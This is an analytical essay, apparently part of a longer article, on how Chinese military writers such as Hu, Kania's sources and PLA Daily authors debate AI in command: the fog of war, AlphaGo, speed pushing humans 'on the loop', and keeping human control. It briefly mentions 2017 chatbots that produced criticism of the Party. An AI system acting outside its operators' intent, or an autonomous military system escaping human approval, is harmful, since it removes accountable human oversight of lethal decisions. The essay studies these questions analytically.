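In their 2025 essay, Rong and Hu make two claims about the limits of AI's abilities. They write that the science of war is practical as well as theoretical, and that AGI is fundamentally incapable of grasping the practical side. They also think that "human nature", by which they mean what culture, history, behaviour and values make of people, is very hard to copy.

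The claim about practice is weak. Rong and Hu are discussing a machine that is by definition about as capable as a person, so it is unclear why it could not learn from practice as a person does. And if commanding requires experience of war, most PLA officers would not qualify either. They use wargames as a substitute, and a machine can play those far more often.

Their remark about machines with no relation to the people they kill is a different kind of argument, because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. So would their statement that people cannot hand over all ethical, political and decision-making questions to AI, although "all" allows for handing over some. This comes close to saying that someone must answer for the decision, but the essay does not discuss who would take the blame when a machine kills the wrong people.

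Rong and Hu also argue that AI must remain under human control because somebody might misuse it in a moment of passion. The essay's English translator found this logic strange, and it is, since the passion is human. The risk of such misuse is a good reason for rules that bind the person giving the orders, and perhaps for requiring a second person to agree.

China also has a political reason for human command. Chen cites the principle that the Party commands the gun, under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Neither a machine nor a colonel would have the right to do so, however capable.

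Arguments for human command that rest on what machines can't do get weaker as machines improve. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the PLA's newspaper may no longer be able to keep its promise that commanders are irreplaceable. If Hu had relied only on machines' limited understanding of situations, each program that read a battlefield better would weaken his case, but he also has moral and political reasons that such improvements don't weaken.

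They can lose their practical effect, though. Suppose a system sends a commander sixty recommendations an hour, each requiring an answer. The commander has one minute per decision, will approve nearly all of them, and remains formally responsible for choices the machine has made. To exercise real judgment, the commander would need more time for each decision or fewer decisions, for instance by setting the aims and forbidden targets in advance and approving only the gravest steps. More time means a slower army, and Rong and Hu, who expect speed to be one of AGI's great advantages, do not say how much of it they would give up.

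## How Hu compares with other Chinese military writers

Other Chinese military writers faced the same choice between speed and human judgment, and several expected much more of AI than Hu did. They disagreed about whether AI can lift the fog of war, what AlphaGo's victory proved, whether fighting will become too fast for people, and which decisions people should still make.

Most of these writers published short opinion pieces, often in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper. Such pieces are not doctrine, and an officer's prediction that human command will end need not affect how units fight. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a long survey of the early debate, Kania (2017) saw no sign of an official PLA strategy for AI or an agreed theory of how it would change war.

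### The fog of war

Li Qiaoming was one of the optimists. In March 2017 Li, a lieutenant general who commanded the army's forces in the Northern Theater Command, argued that big data, cloud computing and networks of connected devices would make command more "scientific". Kania summarizes the aim as overcoming the fog of war and making the battlefield more transparent. In *A Smarter Battlefield?*, Eastwood (2019) found the same hope among PLA theorists more widely.

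Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian (2022) made a bolder prediction in PLA Daily. They wrote that decisions based on intuition and experience belong to an age of small data and will give way to decisions based on complete data. They said AI can find patterns that a commander would miss, produce and rank plans by itself, and test a decision in simulation before anyone acts on it.

An army can't reasonably expect "complete data" in a war, because its most important data are about an enemy who is hiding them. Some of the data don't exist yet, such as how a particular general will react to an attack nobody has tried. Zhou and co-authors do warn that bad data produce bad answers, and they want systems that can recognise forged data, but a good enough decoy would still go undetected.

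By 2026, PLA Daily was printing more sceptical articles. In June of that year, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao wrote that large amounts of information cannot fully clear the fog of war and may create new kinds of fog. They advised commanders to get as much detail as they can, but to practise deciding before the picture is clear. According to a PLA Daily article of 5 November 2026, technology has made the battlefield far more transparent but has not removed uncertainty from command, and that uncertainty is now less visible but present in every link of the chain.

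Suppose, for example, that one program identifies vehicles, another works out which unit they belong to, and three more estimate the unit's strength, route and purpose. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time, but the commander sees a single picture on a screen that doesn't show this uncertainty.

This is close to what Rong and Hu called the "artificial intelligence fog" in January 2025. The similarity doesn't show that Hu influenced the later writers, because Zhu and Cai cite nobody and soldiers have doubted that anyone could clear the fog of war for about as long as the idea has existed.

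The doubters have the better argument that some fog of war will remain, but Li's hope doesn't depend on removing all of it. An army that can find 70% of the enemy's missile launchers has a large advantage over one that can find 30%.

### What Go proved

The PLA reacted quickly to AlphaGo. By 2 April 2016, less than three weeks after the match ended, the journal *China Military Science* had summarised a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization" of command. The participants came from the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission, the National University of Defense Technology, and Hu's own university. Kania names these institutions but not the speakers, so it is unclear whether Hu took part.

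Kania cites the workshop summary as evidence that the PLA expects intelligentized warfare and fears falling a generation behind the American military again. Both claims could be true even if Go were nothing like war.

Other writers did liken Go to war. In a June 2017 PLA Daily article asking whether AI would replace commanders, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the board to the battlefield, the game to the art of war, and the player to a commander facing a mighty army. Kania also cites a January 2017 article by Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, for the view that AlphaGo was a turning point. In this view, the program had shown that a machine could do the kind of analysis and planning that war requires, perhaps better than the human mind.

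The comparison between Go and the battlefield does not answer Hu's objection, which was about hidden information, changing rules and deception. Nobody disputed that Go, like war, has two sides, territory and a need to plan ahead.

The most official endorsement was also more careful. In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department wrote in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that the match had demonstrated AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. Hu could have agreed with most of that, because Hu had doubts about the technology but wanted it to work. The month before, Hu had lectured on the challenge of making command systems intelligent and analyzed Deep Green at length. Kania also describes Hu as working on an AI opponent for the university's wargames, and Hu had done AI research as a visiting scholar at the University of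 California between about 1987 and 1990.

The PLA had the idea of intelligentized warfare before AlphaGo's 2016 match. Pang Hongliang, another professor at Hu's university, had published a book on the subject in the early 2000s. In January 2016, about six weeks before the first game, he wrote in PLA Daily that the intelligentized military revolution was starting to dawn. The match gave people who already believed this a famous example to cite.

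Li Renbo and Huang Jin also urged caution. In September 2017, they published an article whose title Kania translates as "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence". Kania cites it for the view that AI is not all-powerful and that the PLA should choose applications according to real military needs.

### The battlefield singularity

The case for taking people out of the loop rests on speed. According to PLA Daily (2021), the time armed forces needed to observe, work out what was happening, decide and act fell from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours over Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones in Nagorno-Karabakh were finding and striking targets almost at once. PLA Daily concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone had become too slow.

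The figures do not show that command as a whole has sped up this much. The 2020 figure, at least, is about drones hitting individual targets, which is a very different job from deciding where an army should attack.

The "battlefield singularity" is the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the speed of fighting. A simple calculation shows why someone might expect it. Suppose a system takes 30 minutes to find a target and plan a strike, and an officer takes two minutes to approve it. The officer accounts for 6% of the total time. If better software cuts the 30 minutes to ten seconds, the officer accounts for 92%. Further improvements in the software then hardly matter unless the army removes the approval step, and an enemy that has already removed it will shoot first.

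At that point people would move from being "in the loop", where they approve each decision, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and step in when necessary. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people would remain planners, administrators and commanders with the final authority.

Kania attributes this idea to "certain PLA thinkers" and took the report's title from it. But all four supporting endnotes cite the same article, which Chen Hanghui, a lecturer at the Nanjing Army Command College, published on 18 March 2016, three days after the Go match ended. A single article is poor evidence of what the PLA as a whole expects.

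Liu Guozhi, a much more senior officer, directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. He said in March 2017 that AI would lead to a profound military revolution, and warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". Yet he thought the highest form of future intelligence would be a hybrid of human and machine. This is closer to Chen Hanghui's view than it may seem, because an officer who supervises a thousand drones is also part of a hybrid. The hard question is what happens when the human disagrees with the machine's choice and has only seconds to decide.

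Iida Masafumi (2020), writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found that PLA writers generally expected people and machines to make decisions together. These writers expected drones to do most of the fighting at the front and people to move back to deciding strategy and directing campaigns.

Dividing the work this way greatly weakens the singularity argument. Waiting for human approval to stop an incoming missile may well be fatal, and air defences on land and at sea were already highly automated by 2017. But moving a division takes days, so a commander who spends an hour deciding whether to move it loses very little. Hu's wargames train people for these slower decisions. Rong and Hu left open whether machines should fire on their own, but a commander can keep control of a campaign whatever the PLA decides about that.

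### What people keep

Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng proposed in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026 that people do the qualitative work and machines the quantitative. Algorithms would connect data from radio, computer networks and other sources within seconds, and might learn an enemy commander's habits from intercepted communications. This would free people to make strategic judgments, weigh values and think creatively.

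Zhang and Meng also think that commanders should settle for a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, because uncertainty is growing and the best plan keeps changing. This is sensible advice. For example, a defender might think there is a 70% chance that an attack will come from the north. Massing every unit there gives a 95% chance of holding against a northern attack but only 30% against a southern one, while splitting the force gives 75% against either. Massing is then the best plan, with a 75.5% chance of holding overall, compared with 75% for splitting. But if the real chance of a northern attack is 60%, the chance of holding with massed units falls to 69%, while the split force stays at 75%. If the enemy notices the massed units and attacks from the south, their chance of holding falls to 30%.

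The rest of Zhang and Meng's article doesn't keep to this division between quality and quantity, though, because it gives machines a lot of qualitative work. They expect AI to be deeply involved in understanding the situation, analysing threats and drafting plans. They write that the art of command will no longer be the sudden insight of a few geniuses, since a system can store it and improve it. A machine may show commanders that their intuition is wrong, or propose something they never considered.

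Nine days later, a PLA Daily article of 3 December 2026 divided the work differently. It assigned fast calculation, pattern recognition and the processing of large amounts of information to algorithms, and left people to understand complex situations, grasp the nature of war, judge values and bear the final responsibility. The earlier article, in the same newspaper, had given machines a large part in understanding the situation, while this one treated it as a core human strength. Hu had named understanding the situation as a central difficulty in 2017, and Chinese military writers still haven't agreed on whether people or machines should do it.

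Like Rong and Hu's 2025 essay, the December article combines a claim about what machines cannot do with a moral reason for keeping people in charge.

| Writer | Can AI lift the fog? | Does Go carry over to command? | Will speed push people out of the loop? | What stays human? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and co-authors, 2016–2025 | Not completely | The match doesn't show it | Unresolved for firing weapons | At least some ethical, political and command decisions |
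| Chen Hanghui, 2016 | – | – | Yes, out of most decisions in combat | Planning and final authority |
| Li Qiaoming, 2017 | It can make the battlefield more transparent | – | – | – |
| Liu Guozhi, 2017 | – | – | People and machines will combine | A share in hybrid intelligence |
| Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, 2017 | – | They liken the board to a battlefield | – | – |
| Zhou and co-authors, 2022 | It helps greatly if the data are good | – | People step in at key moments | The leading role |
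| Zhu and Cai, 2026 | No, and it may add fog | – | – | Deciding on incomplete information |
| Zhang and Meng, 2026 | No, uncertainty is growing | – | – | Strategy, values and creative thought |

A dash means only that the accounts used here give no clear view on the question.

### Technical doubt or Party control

Many of these writers are cautious, perhaps because they think the machines aren't good enough. Or they may be reflecting the Party's wish to keep control of its army, which would be a reason not to give a machine authority however good it was.

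The reasons they give are mostly technical. Zhou and co-authors worry about bad data, "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and misunderstandings between people and machines. According to Kania, PLA researchers also complained about the shortage of training data. But an officer writing in the army's newspaper is unlikely to say that the leadership doesn't trust its subordinates, so the lack of such statements proves little.

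The PLA's treatment of its own officers provides better evidence. Kania describes a habit of concentrating authority at the top, and a practice called "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves. Information technology made the habit worse. A PLA Daily article of 18 October 2026 called for more flexible command and for delegating authority as circumstances change, provided that command remained centralised and unified. Leaders who are reluctant to let officers act alone will probably also be reluctant to delegate decisions to AI.

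They would also worry about loyalty. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they produced criticism of the Party that included the words "corrupt and incompetent". This was embarrassing, but similar behavior in a system with authority over troops would be much more serious.

But a wish for control can also make AI more attractive. Software that lets headquarters see and direct every unit gives the people there more power, and Kania suggested that the PLA might use AI to get around subordinates it does not trust. Wang and Dotson (2019) describe a similar ambition in the work of Li Minghai, a senior colonel at Hu's university. Li wanted to build what he called the "algorithm game" into future operations to help the PLA achieve "war control", which includes managing how far a conflict escalates. The Party may therefore favour AI that helps its leaders decide everything,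 even though it has reason to oppose AI that decides in their place.

An army can be cautious without answering to a ruling party. The American military was reluctant to remove people from decision-making for legal and ethical reasons, and in 2017 Kania thought the PLA might be less reluctant to do so.

Improvements in AI help separate the explanations, because they should reduce technical doubt but not the Party's wish for control. AI has improved enormously since 2016, yet PLA Daily was still insisting in December 2026 that human wisdom is irreplaceable. This somewhat favours the control explanation, but not decisively, because enemies still hide their intentions and the moral argument about responsibility would also have survived better machines.

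Both explanations are probably partly right. Technical doubt explains most of what the writers argue, and Party control helps explain why they discuss replacing intuition, staff work and front-line soldiers but not the authority of the Central Military Commission. Attributing the Party's motive to Hu personally would be a guess, because in their 2025 essay Rong and Hu base their case for human control on uncertainty, danger and ethics.
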